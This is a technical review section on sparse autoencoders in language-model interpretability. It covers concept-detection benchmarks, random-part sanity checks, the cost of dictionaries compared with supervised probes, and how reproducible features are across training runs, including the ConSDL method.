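Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, asked whether SAE features separate concepts better than the model's own neurons. By "neuron" they mean one coordinate of the hidden state, not a unit in a feed-forward layer. Their score compares the distributions f₁, …, f_k of a neuron's or feature's values on k different concepts:

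separability = √( (H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the values have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

Suppose the two concepts are sports and business, and a feature's value is high on 80% of sports texts and 20% of business texts, and low on the rest. In the average of the two distributions, high and low are equally likely, so its entropy H(M) is 1 bit. Each concept's distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The separability is √(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.53, and the feature's AUROC for sports is 0.80.

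Averaged over all coordinates or features, the scores for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Dataset | Coordinates | SAE, about 16,000 features | SAE, about 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4 classes) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

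SAE features did better on every dataset, and the larger dictionary did better than the smaller one. Fereidouni and colleagues also listed the 80 most active units for each concept and measured how many appeared on every list. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for coordinates and about 18% for the smaller SAE.

These results are good evidence that SAE features are more selective than coordinates, but a selective feature can still be a poor detector. A feature automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept. A feature active on 3 of 1,000 sports texts and nowhere else would therefore score 1, but its AUROC for sports would be only 0.5015. Coordinates of the hidden state are almost never exactly zero, so they can't benefit from this rule, while large dictionaries have many rarely active features that can. Coordinates are also a weak baseline because the residual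 stream has no preferred set of axes.

Neurons in the feed-forward layers are a stronger baseline. In Karvonen and colleagues' test of automatic labels, Gemma Scope features clearly beat these too.

### SAEs with random parts

Beating coordinates doesn't show that an SAE's training found the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They used three controls:

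- With a frozen decoder, every feature's decoder row stays at its random starting value. In the best version, these random rows have the same overall pattern of variation as real activations.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each row can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features activate stay random. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

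The soft-frozen control came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder rows had barely moved from their random starting values. This led Korznikov and colleagues to suspect that SAEs might achieve most of their results without learning new directions.

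They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens and ran SAEBench's probing test, in which guessing gives 0.50. These are the mean accuracies for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B over three random seeds:

| Version | Layer 12, one feature | Layer 12, five features | Layer 19, one feature | Layer 19, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
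| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

The controls also did well on other tests. Automatic labels for the soft-frozen features were almost as accurate as those for fully trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.728 and the trained SAE 0.720. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, and that current tests aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

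The fully trained SAE scores 0.029 to 0.126 higher than every control in the table, so "match" is too strong a word for detection. Across all models, designs and controls, its advantage in single-feature probing was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons. With only three seeds per version, a non-significant result doesn't mean two versions are equal.

The controls also differ in how well they test detection. A feature detects a concept with its encoder column, and the frozen-decoder SAE has a fully trained encoder, so its score of 0.692 is weak evidence about how well random detectors work. The same is true of one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder, which scored 0.702, against 0.704 for the fully trained version.

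The frozen encoder is the relevant control, and it did significantly worse than the trained SAE in every single-feature comparison on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, its best features did about as well as the best raw coordinates (0.638 and 0.65). But it still achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing at layer 12, and about 70% at layer 19. A large part of an SAE's score on this test evidently doesn't depend on learning when each feature should be active.

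### Why random directions can detect concepts

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the random controls' success partly to dictionary size. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

Suppose the best possible direction separates two equally common classes with 95% accuracy. The scores of each class form a bell curve, and a threshold halfway between the curves lies 1.645 standard deviations from each centre. Now use a different direction that has a cosine of c with the best one. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor of c, and

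accuracy = Φ(1.645 × c)

where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations above its centre. A single random direction in a space of n dimensions usually has a cosine of less than 1/√n, but the best of many does much better. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, though much of their variation may lie in far fewer. With 100 dimensions, typical results are:

| Random directions to choose from | Cosine of the best one | Accuracy |
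|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 2,304 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 73,728 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

If the activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only 0.56. The frozen encoder's scores of 0.638 and 0.722 fall between these two figures.

The winning direction is untrained, but it points partly towards the concept, so it also works on new texts. The useless features in the earlier example had random scores, so any that did well on the training texts were only lucky.

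The dictionary doesn't have to be huge, either. In the table, the first hundred directions give most of the improvement, and going from 2,304 to 73,728 adds only 0.04. Rumbelow's dictionary of 226 regions also did well on AxBench. AxBench's main comparison doesn't include a random dictionary, so we can't tell how much of SAE-A's 0.917 comes from the SAE's training and how much from the search.

### SAEs trained on random models

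Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. If an SAE test gives a random model the same score as a trained one, the test can't be measuring what the model has learned.

Karvonen and colleagues followed this up with TopK SAEs of about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using both the finished model and a copy with its initial random weights. Automatic labels were only slightly more accurate for the finished model's features, which supports Heap and colleagues' concern. In probing, however, the finished model's SAEs did much better than the random model's, which did about as well as raw coordinates of the residual stream, or worse.

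A linear probe on the random model's full activations still reached 84%, compared with 94% on the finished model. A random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can presumably learn which words matter, much as the bag-of-words baseline does. High accuracy on these tasks therefore doesn't require activations that represent the meaning of the text. The SAEs on the random model also got higher TPP scores, although Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing such scores across models whose probes start at different accuracies.

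### What can be said in defence of SAEs

The frozen-part experiments are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear from their headline scores, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Someone who only wants a detector can use any feature that works on new texts, whether or not its direction was learned. The controls matter more to someone who takes a high score as evidence that the model uses the feature's concept. The relevant number for that claim is the margin over the random control, which is about 0.08 for a single feature.

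The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A row that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen row has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary concept's direction exactly, but training can still bring a row much closer to that direction.

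They also tried tighter limits, which weaken this defence. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, a row could have a cosine of at most about 0.31 with such a direction. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but single-feature accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. The encoder was still free to learn in both cases, which may be why accuracy fell so little.

Testing one feature at a time could also be unfair to SAEs if they represent concepts with groups of features. Korznikov and colleagues reply that even with five features, the best control was only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. They add that people label and steer individual features, which makes little sense if only groups have meanings.

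Experiments on artificial activations, where the true features are known, give both sides some support. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. For detecting rare concepts, this low recovery is a more serious problem than a small margin over a random control, because the dictionary may contain no suitable feature.

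Chanin tested whether probing scores can at least identify the better SAEs. Across 35 SAEs trained on other artificial data, single-feature accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. The correlation was only 0.01 for features too rare for the SAE to have room for, so the scores do depend on what an SAE has learned. But with 16 features instead of one, the scores barely distinguished the SAEs. Almost all scored above 0.99 on the features they had room for, although the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

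## What each method costs

Making a concept detector can involve up to four steps: building a dictionary or a direction, obtaining feature labels or example texts, matching a feature to the concept, and running the detector on every token. SAEs take a lot of resources mainly because of the first step, building the dictionary. The later steps can take as few resources as they do for a probe, but only if the experimenter chooses features by their labels, and SAEs detect concepts worst when features are chosen that way.

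### Building the dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Training the whole suite took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Much of the computation in training an SAE goes into collecting the activations. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. An SAE with 16,384 features has 2,304 × 16,384 ≈ 37.7 million weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder. Training uses each weight about three times per token, for a total of about 226 million multiplications, less than a tenth of the language model's number.

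Lieberum and colleagues therefore saved the activations to disk, about 20 pebibytes in all. For one site in Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model one more time. The same saved activations can also be used for several SAEs with different sparsity levels. An SAE with about 131,000 features takes 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens take about a day.

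Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, the newer and larger project. In the technical paper, Google DeepMind still says that SAE suites take more resources than probing.

A supervised direction needs far less data than an SAE. The 144 training texts for an AxBench concept contain about 17,000 tokens, roughly 230,000 times fewer than the smallest Gemma Scope SAE was trained on. DiffMean runs the model over the texts once and takes two averages of the activations. A linear probe can reuse the same activations, while ReFT-r1 makes three training passes through the model.

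Other dictionaries can take more or less compute to train than an SAE. Leask and colleagues describe ITDA, their dictionary of stored activations, as 100 times faster to train. But for GPT-2 small, they report 8 minutes for ITDA and two to eight hours for an SAE, which makes ITDA 15 to 60 times faster. ITDA also needs fewer tokens, which matters more for large models. They built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU, using a million activations, though collecting those activations still requires machines that can run the models.

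Choi and colleagues replace the SAE's encoder with a separate search for each activation, which makes both training and use slower. They timed several designs on an H100, a data-centre GPU, with 12,288 features and activations from Pythia-160M. These times leave out the language model itself:

| Design | Training, microseconds per token | Running, microseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.97 | 0.14 |
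| TopK | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| BatchTopK | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Matryoshka | 2.02 | 0.24 |
| Matching pursuit | 7.14 | 31.06 |
| Choi and colleagues' method (ConSDL) | 10.45 | 8.22 |

On the 500 million tokens used for training, a ReLU SAE would take about 8 minutes and ConSDL about an hour and a half. ConSDL runs 59 times slower than a ReLU SAE. It takes 35 steps per activation, and each step goes through the whole dictionary about twice. The matching-pursuit design is slower to run than to train because its search was limited to 10 steps during training but can continue to 128 active features in use.

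### Labels for features

A label is cheap if a small model writes it in one attempt. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the price per label at about $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini and $0.003 with GPT-4o, so labelling 16,384 features costs about $3 with GPT-4o mini or $50 with GPT-4o.

Labelling features more carefully costs much more. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a model tests and revises each label four times. With GPT-4o mini, this takes 13 calls and costs $0.006 per feature, 34 times the price of a single attempt. With frontier models, the projected cost is at most $0.13 per feature. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), GPT-5.2 writes each label and GPT-5 mini evaluates it, which costs about $0.0235 per feature, or $385 for 16,384 features.

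Checking a feature's label can cost more than writing it. In the most expensive check, a language model predicts how active the feature is on each token. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), this costs $2.19 per feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking only which passages activate the feature costs about $0.055 with the same model, or $0.006 with Llama 70B. This simpler check agrees with human ratings about as well as the token-by-token check does (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60).

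### Examples for directions, and 16,000 of them at once

Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each text that GPT-4o mini wrote. At that price, the 144 texts for each concept cost less than $0.009, and the texts for 16,000 concepts cost less than $140.

This is an upper bound, because all concepts share the same negatives. The dataset for 16,000 concepts has 1,152,216 training texts, made up of 72 positives for each concept and 216 shared negatives. The actual cost should therefore have been under $70.

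A concept may not need that many texts. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on ten concepts with 6 to 144 examples each. More examples improved detection at the earlier layers, though the trend was less clear on the 9B model. Scores eventually levelled off as examples were added. The cost falls in proportion to the number of texts.

Wu and colleagues used these cheap texts to build supervised dictionaries as large as an SAE's. They computed a DiffMean direction and a ReFT-r1 direction for each of 15,582 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and for each of 16,000 concepts at the same layer of the 9B model. They released both kinds of dictionary and put a ReFT-r1 dictionary on Neuronpedia, where people can browse it like an SAE.

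The team did not create test texts for the full sets, so there is no AUROC for all 16,000 concepts. The best available evidence is the 500-concept benchmark, where both methods scored far higher at these two sites than SAE features chosen by their labels. The released directions may do slightly worse because their training texts average 62 tokens instead of about 100.

A large supervised dictionary can also reduce the work needed to detect later concepts. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to turn a concept's description into a ReFT-r1 direction, leaving the 500 test concepts out of the training data. The directions it generated for the test concepts, without any examples of them, scored 0.945 and 0.965, or 0.02 and 0.001 below directions trained on examples. But the test concepts came from the same lists of SAE labels as the training concepts, so the method may work less well for a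 moderator's list of threats.

A learned linear map, plus a constant, can convert directions for one model into directions for another. Directions converted from the 2B model to the 9B model scored 0.974, slightly above the 0.966 for directions trained on the 9B model. A developer with such a map could train directions for new concepts on the small model and convert them for the large one. But learning the map requires thousands of directions for the same concepts in both models.

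### Matching and running

An SAE feature has to be matched to a concept after training, whereas a probe or a DiffMean direction is built for a concept chosen in advance. Searching Neuronpedia's feature labels for a match requires no labelled texts. SAE-A instead chooses a feature using labelled texts, and the same texts could be used to train a probe.

Running a linear detector on one token of Gemma 2 2B takes 2,304 multiplications, and so does running a ReLU or JumpReLU feature. This is less than a millionth of the model's own computation, so the detector adds almost no computation if the model is already running.

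Whether a TopK feature is active depends on all the others, so computing even one requires running the whole encoder. That takes 2,304 × 16,384 = 37,748,736 multiplications, or about 1.5% of the model's computation. A TopK encoder with a million features would need about 2.4 billion, nearly as many as the model itself. The number of multiplications is the same for one concept as for all of them, so the TopK design wastes the least when someone monitors thousands of concepts at once. A supervised dictionary of 16,384 directions would need just as many multiplications.

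Prompting requires a call to a language model for every text. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini. At those prices, a call costs $0.00012 if the instructions and text take 400 tokens and the explanation and rating take 100. A monitor that checks a million messages a day for one concept would cost $120 a day. The examples for a probe cost as much as about 70 such calls, so a probe soon becomes cheaper if the developer can read the model's activations.

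The table summarizes what each method requires for one concept, using Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 features unless another model is listed. Figures without a source come from the calculations above.

| Method | Building | Labels or examples | Matching | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 4 billion tokens (Lieberum and colleagues) | $0.0002 per feature (*Semantic Regexes*) to $0.0235 (*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*) | Free by label; under $0.009 with examples (Wu and colleagues) | 2,304 multiplications per token; 37.7 million for TopK |
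| DiffMean or probe | About 17,000 tokens | Under $0.009 per concept (Wu and colleagues) | None | 2,304 multiplications per token |
| ReFT-r1 | Three passes over the examples (Wu and colleagues) | Under $0.009 per concept (Wu and colleagues) | None | 2,304 multiplications per token |
| Prompting | None | A description | None | About $0.00012 per text |
| Individual neuron | None | A label per neuron | By label or examples | Nothing extra, since the model already computes it |
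| ITDA | 8 minutes on GPT-2 small (Leask and colleagues) | Free labels from the source texts | By label or examples | A search through the whole dictionary |
| ConSDL | 11 times a ReLU SAE's training time on Pythia-160M (Choi and colleagues) | As for an SAE | As for an SAE | 59 times a ReLU SAE's full encoder on Pythia-160M (Choi and colleagues) |

### When an SAE pays for itself

An SAE has a large fixed cost and may then offer cheap detectors, while supervised directions cost a little for each concept. The SAE becomes cheaper after this many concepts:

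N = (cost of training the SAE + cost of labelling its features) / (cost of one supervised direction − cost of matching one feature)

Lieberum and colleagues give no dollar figures, but a rough estimate is possible for an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 2B:

1. Training needs four times as many multiplications per token as the ReLU SAE that Choi and colleagues timed, or about 3.9 microseconds on an H100. For 4 billion tokens, that is 4.3 hours.
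2. Running the language model over the same tokens needs 11.5 times as many multiplications. At the same speed, that is about 50 hours.
3. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, these 54 hours cost about $162.
4. Labels from GPT-4o mini add about $3, for a total of $165.

A DiffMean direction costs about $0.009, nearly all of it for examples. If the experimenter chooses SAE features by their labels, matching is free, and N = 165/0.009, or about 18,000 concepts. The dictionary has only 16,384 features, so this SAE never pays for itself. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

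| Assumption | Fixed cost of the SAE | Cost of a supervised direction | SAE becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | $165 | $0.009 | 18,000 concepts |
| Everything runs four times as fast | $44 | $0.009 | 5,000 |
| Ten SAEs trained on the same activations, one kept | $281 | $0.009 | 31,000 |
| Labels at $0.0235 per feature | $547 | $0.009 | 59,000 |
| People label the examples for $0.50 each | $165 | $72 | 2 |
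| Public SAE, new labels from GPT-4o mini | $3 | $0.009 | 350 |
| Public SAE with public labels | $0 | $0.009 | 0 |
| Features chosen with the same examples | Any | $0.009 | Never |

The estimate leaves out storage, failed runs and salaries, which would probably raise the SAE's cost more than the other detector's. It also doesn't account for differences in performance, and SAE features chosen by their labels did much worse than the other detector on AxBench. Choosing features with examples removes most of that gap, but it also removes the saving.

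Human labelling affects the cost comparison most. Language models can write texts about the Golden Gate Bridge for almost nothing, but some concepts require real examples and expert judgement. At $0.50 a text, labelling 144 examples costs $72 per concept, and an SAE whose features have accurate labels would pay for itself by the third concept. Using fewer examples would reduce the SAE's advantage.

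### Free SAEs and concepts nobody has named

The weights of both Gemma Scope suites are free to download and Neuronpedia's labels are free to search, so choosing a feature by its label is cheaper than making a supervised direction, even for one concept. But the saving is less than a cent per concept, or about $9 for a thousand, which is a poor reason to accept a much worse detector. A free SAE is more attractive to someone who has no suitable source of examples, or who wants to browse features before deciding what to detect.

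If a model has no public SAE, the developer has to pay the fixed cost of training one. That cost is higher for larger models, because running them over billions of tokens takes more compute. The cost of having an outside model write examples doesn't depend on which model the developer monitors.

The formula doesn't apply when nobody can name the concept in advance, because there is no description from which to write examples. In this case, the $165 for the SAE buys a list of 16,384 candidate concepts, and the alternatives are other ways to produce such a list. One is an ITDA dictionary, which needs about 1.2 million tokens. Gemma 2 2B could process these in about a minute at the speed assumed above, but ITDA reconstructs this model's activations much less accurately than the SAE does. Once a feature from either dictionary has suggested a concept, a supervised direction for it costs about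 a cent more.

An SAE could also save money for a company that wants to search old messages for concepts it thinks of later. A new probe needs the old activations, which take 9,216 bytes per token to store (2,304 numbers at 32-bit precision), while the positions and values of 100 active SAE features take about 800 bytes. If the company stores neither, it has to run the model again, which would cost about $150 for 4 billion tokens under the same assumptions. However, a detector built on the stored features could use only the information the SAE kept.

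## Whether features and rankings repeat

An SAE is the result of a single training run, which starts from random numbers. A second run with different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary, which may lack some of the first run's features. Retraining could also change a method's detection score on the same test, and two benchmarks could rank the same methods differently. These three possibilities need separate tests, because a detection score can stay almost constant while the features behind it change.

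### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so the researchers first matched them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately. A feature counted as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama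 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features have clear meanings. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Someone looking for legal citations might find a good feature in one SAE and none in the other.

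The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAEs more features or let more of them be active per token, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These differences partly explain why earlier checks found more agreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose cite findings that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features, but those were smaller ReLU SAEs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds at three layers.

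Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. AxBench, the study of 113 datasets and the harmful-intent test all used Gemma Scope in their main experiments, so they don't show how much their SAE scores depend on the seed.

### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. For each feature in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that had a feature with a similar decoder direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This share averaged about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, because this test is easier to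 pass, since it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are smaller.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs have it and unstable if at most 5% do. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The labels of unstable features also mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11%). The team then removed features from the SAE, four unstable ones for every stable one to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

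This is fairly encouraging for concept detection, since monitors are more likely to be used to detect topics than fragments of words. But whether the dictionary has a suitable feature for a rare concept may still depend on chance.

Unstable features from different runs can still span the same subspace. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No two of these have a cosine similarity above 0.67, so the runs share no features by the usual threshold, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the unstable features of one run lay mostly in a subspace that the other runs' unstable features also occupied, but each run learned different directions within it.

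### Two measures of consistency

A threshold of 0.7 treats similarities of 0.69 and 0.10 alike. Choi and colleagues instead average over all the matched pairs:

decoder cosine similarity (DCS) = average of cos(d, d′)

mean coefficient correlation (MCC) = average of corr(z, z′)

Here d and d′ are the decoder directions of two matched features, and z and z′ are the features' values on the same inputs. The second formula uses the Pearson correlation. Both formulas use the same one-to-one matching of decoder directions.

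The average similarity between two runs depends on the matching rule. Suppose the first run has features for French and Quebec, and the second has features for French and something else. The first run's French and Quebec features have similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 to the second run's French feature, and the Quebec feature has a similarity of 0.40 to the second run's other feature. Matching each of the first run's features to its nearest neighbour gives an average of 0.875. One-to-one matching gives (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675, because only one feature can be matched to the second run's French feature.

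Two features can also have the same decoder direction but be active at different times. In the absorption example, the feature for words beginning with L kept its decoder row but was inactive on "lion". If one run has absorption and the other doesn't, the two L features might have these values:

| Run | lamp | ladder | lion | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

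The decoder similarity is 1, but the correlation is only 0.58. MCC is the more relevant measure for concept detection because detection uses a feature's values, not its decoder row.

### Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues argue that such a list may exist, and that ordinary SAEs are too small to contain all of it.

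They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed but very long list. A dictionary with room for only m features can't include them all. Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough dictionary still approximately recovers atomic feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. They call this the recovery principle. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more and more features, starting with the most common.

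For example, suppose the i-th most common feature is active on a share 0.5/i² of inputs, and C = 1. With 100 dictionary entries, T is about 0.005, and the guarantee covers the 10 most common features. With 10,000 entries, T is about 0.00005, and it covers the 100 most common. The number of guaranteed features rises tenfold, but their share of the dictionary falls from 10% to 1%. So the number of shared features could grow with dictionary size even though Paulo and Belrose found that their share falls. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

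Intuitively, merged features are inefficient. A small dictionary that saved space with a single entry for "tree beside a pavement" would need another entry to cancel the pavement when describing a tree on its own. Separate entries for trees and pavements would describe both scenes with no more features. This reasoning fails for two concepts that always occur together, and the theorem excludes such cases.

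Peng and colleagues tested the theory on TopK SAEs for two embedding models:

- About 70% of the decoder directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text had matches for 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, which depend much more on the data, the figure was usually about 1% and never above 15%.
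- The best feature for inputs beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab" in the smallest SAE. This fell to 24% with 2,048 features and rose to 95% with 131,072.

The last result suggests that a general feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and then return. The dip went away when the smaller SAEs could have as many active features as the largest, so it may come from too tight a limit on active features rather than from dictionary size.

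These experiments don't settle the disagreement. The main tests vary the SAE's size and training data rather than only the seed, and the activations come from embedding models. The team names residual streams as a natural next test. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary, but Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, where training can get stuck.

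The theory also requires the right number of active features per input, which nobody knows for a real model. Peng and colleagues suspect that earlier SAEs had too few, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, allowing more lowered the overlap. Allowing too many can also make an SAE recover fewer of the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 artificial features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features per input, but only 23.4% with 50.

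### ConSDL and a search for each activation

Choi and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to the SAE's encoder, which computes every feature's value in a single pass. These values are often wrong when feature directions overlap. Training then fits the dictionary to the wrong values, which may cause different runs to learn different dictionaries.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains only the second concept, at strength 2, so the activation is (1.2, 1.6). If the encoder takes the activation's dot product with each direction, it gives 2 for the second concept but also 1.2 for the first, which is absent. A bias of −1.2 would remove this error but would also hide the first concept when it is present at a strength below 1.2. With only two directions, better encoder weights could undo the overlap, but no single linear map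 can do this for thousands of directions in a space with fewer dimensions than directions.

Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For every activation x, it searches for the non-negative values a that minimise

½‖x − aW_dec − b_dec‖² + λ · (sum of a)

The search starts with every value at zero. Each step changes the values to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small constant, and sets any negative values to zero. In the example, with λ = 0.1 and no bias, the search correctly gives 0 for the first concept, but gives 1.9 for the second because the penalty shrinks it.

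ConSDL therefore refits the values by keeping the same active features and minimising the reconstruction error again without the penalty, which changes 1.9 back to 2. It then holds these values fixed while it updates the dictionary. It alternates between these two stages throughout training.

The third part of the method penalizes near-duplicate features. For each active feature, ConSDL finds the most similar other feature active on the same input. If their cosine similarity s exceeds a margin μ, the pair adds roughly (s − μ)² to the loss. With a margin of 0.5, a pair with similarity 0.9 would add 0.16, and a pair with similarity 0.4 would add nothing.

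On Pythia-160M, with 12,288 features, the search without refitting or the similarity penalty left 9,767 features that were never active, and the DCS between runs was 0.29. Adding refitting removed the inactive features and raised the DCS to 0.84, but left 3,191 near-duplicates. Adding the penalty as well removed the near-duplicates and lowered the DCS slightly, to 0.81. Duplicates can inflate the DCS because copies of one direction in both runs count as several good matches.

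### Tests where the true features are known

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, built from known directions with about 60 active at a time. They used four dictionary sizes and four levels of inequality in how often features occur, for 16 settings in all. This table gives the DCS between the learned and true dictionaries in the four most extreme settings:

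| Method | 3,072 features, equally common | 3,072 features, very unequal | 12,288 features, equally common | 12,288 features, very unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Unrelated dictionaries of this size would score about 0.15, so the lowest scores are close to chance. ConSDL's DCS was between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 16 settings, and its MCC was between 0.90 and 1.00. The table may explain why earlier studies of artificial data disagreed about whether SAEs can recover true features, since almost every method succeeds in the first column.

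To check the explanation about encoders, the team kept trained dictionaries fixed and replaced only the encoder's values with values found by search. For a ReLU SAE that had learned the dictionary well, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE that had learned almost none of its dictionary, it stayed at 0.02. Because a better search doesn't help when the dictionary is bad, ConSDL has to use the search during training.

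Across these experiments, methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for DCS and 0.99 for MCC. Matching pursuit was a clear exception for DCS. With 12,288 features of very unequal frequency, its runs had a DCS of 0.60 with each other but only 0.19 with the true features, so they agreed on the wrong directions. Their MCC was 0.05, so the problem was visible in the feature values. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise caution that a feature's recurrence across runs doesn't validate its meaning.

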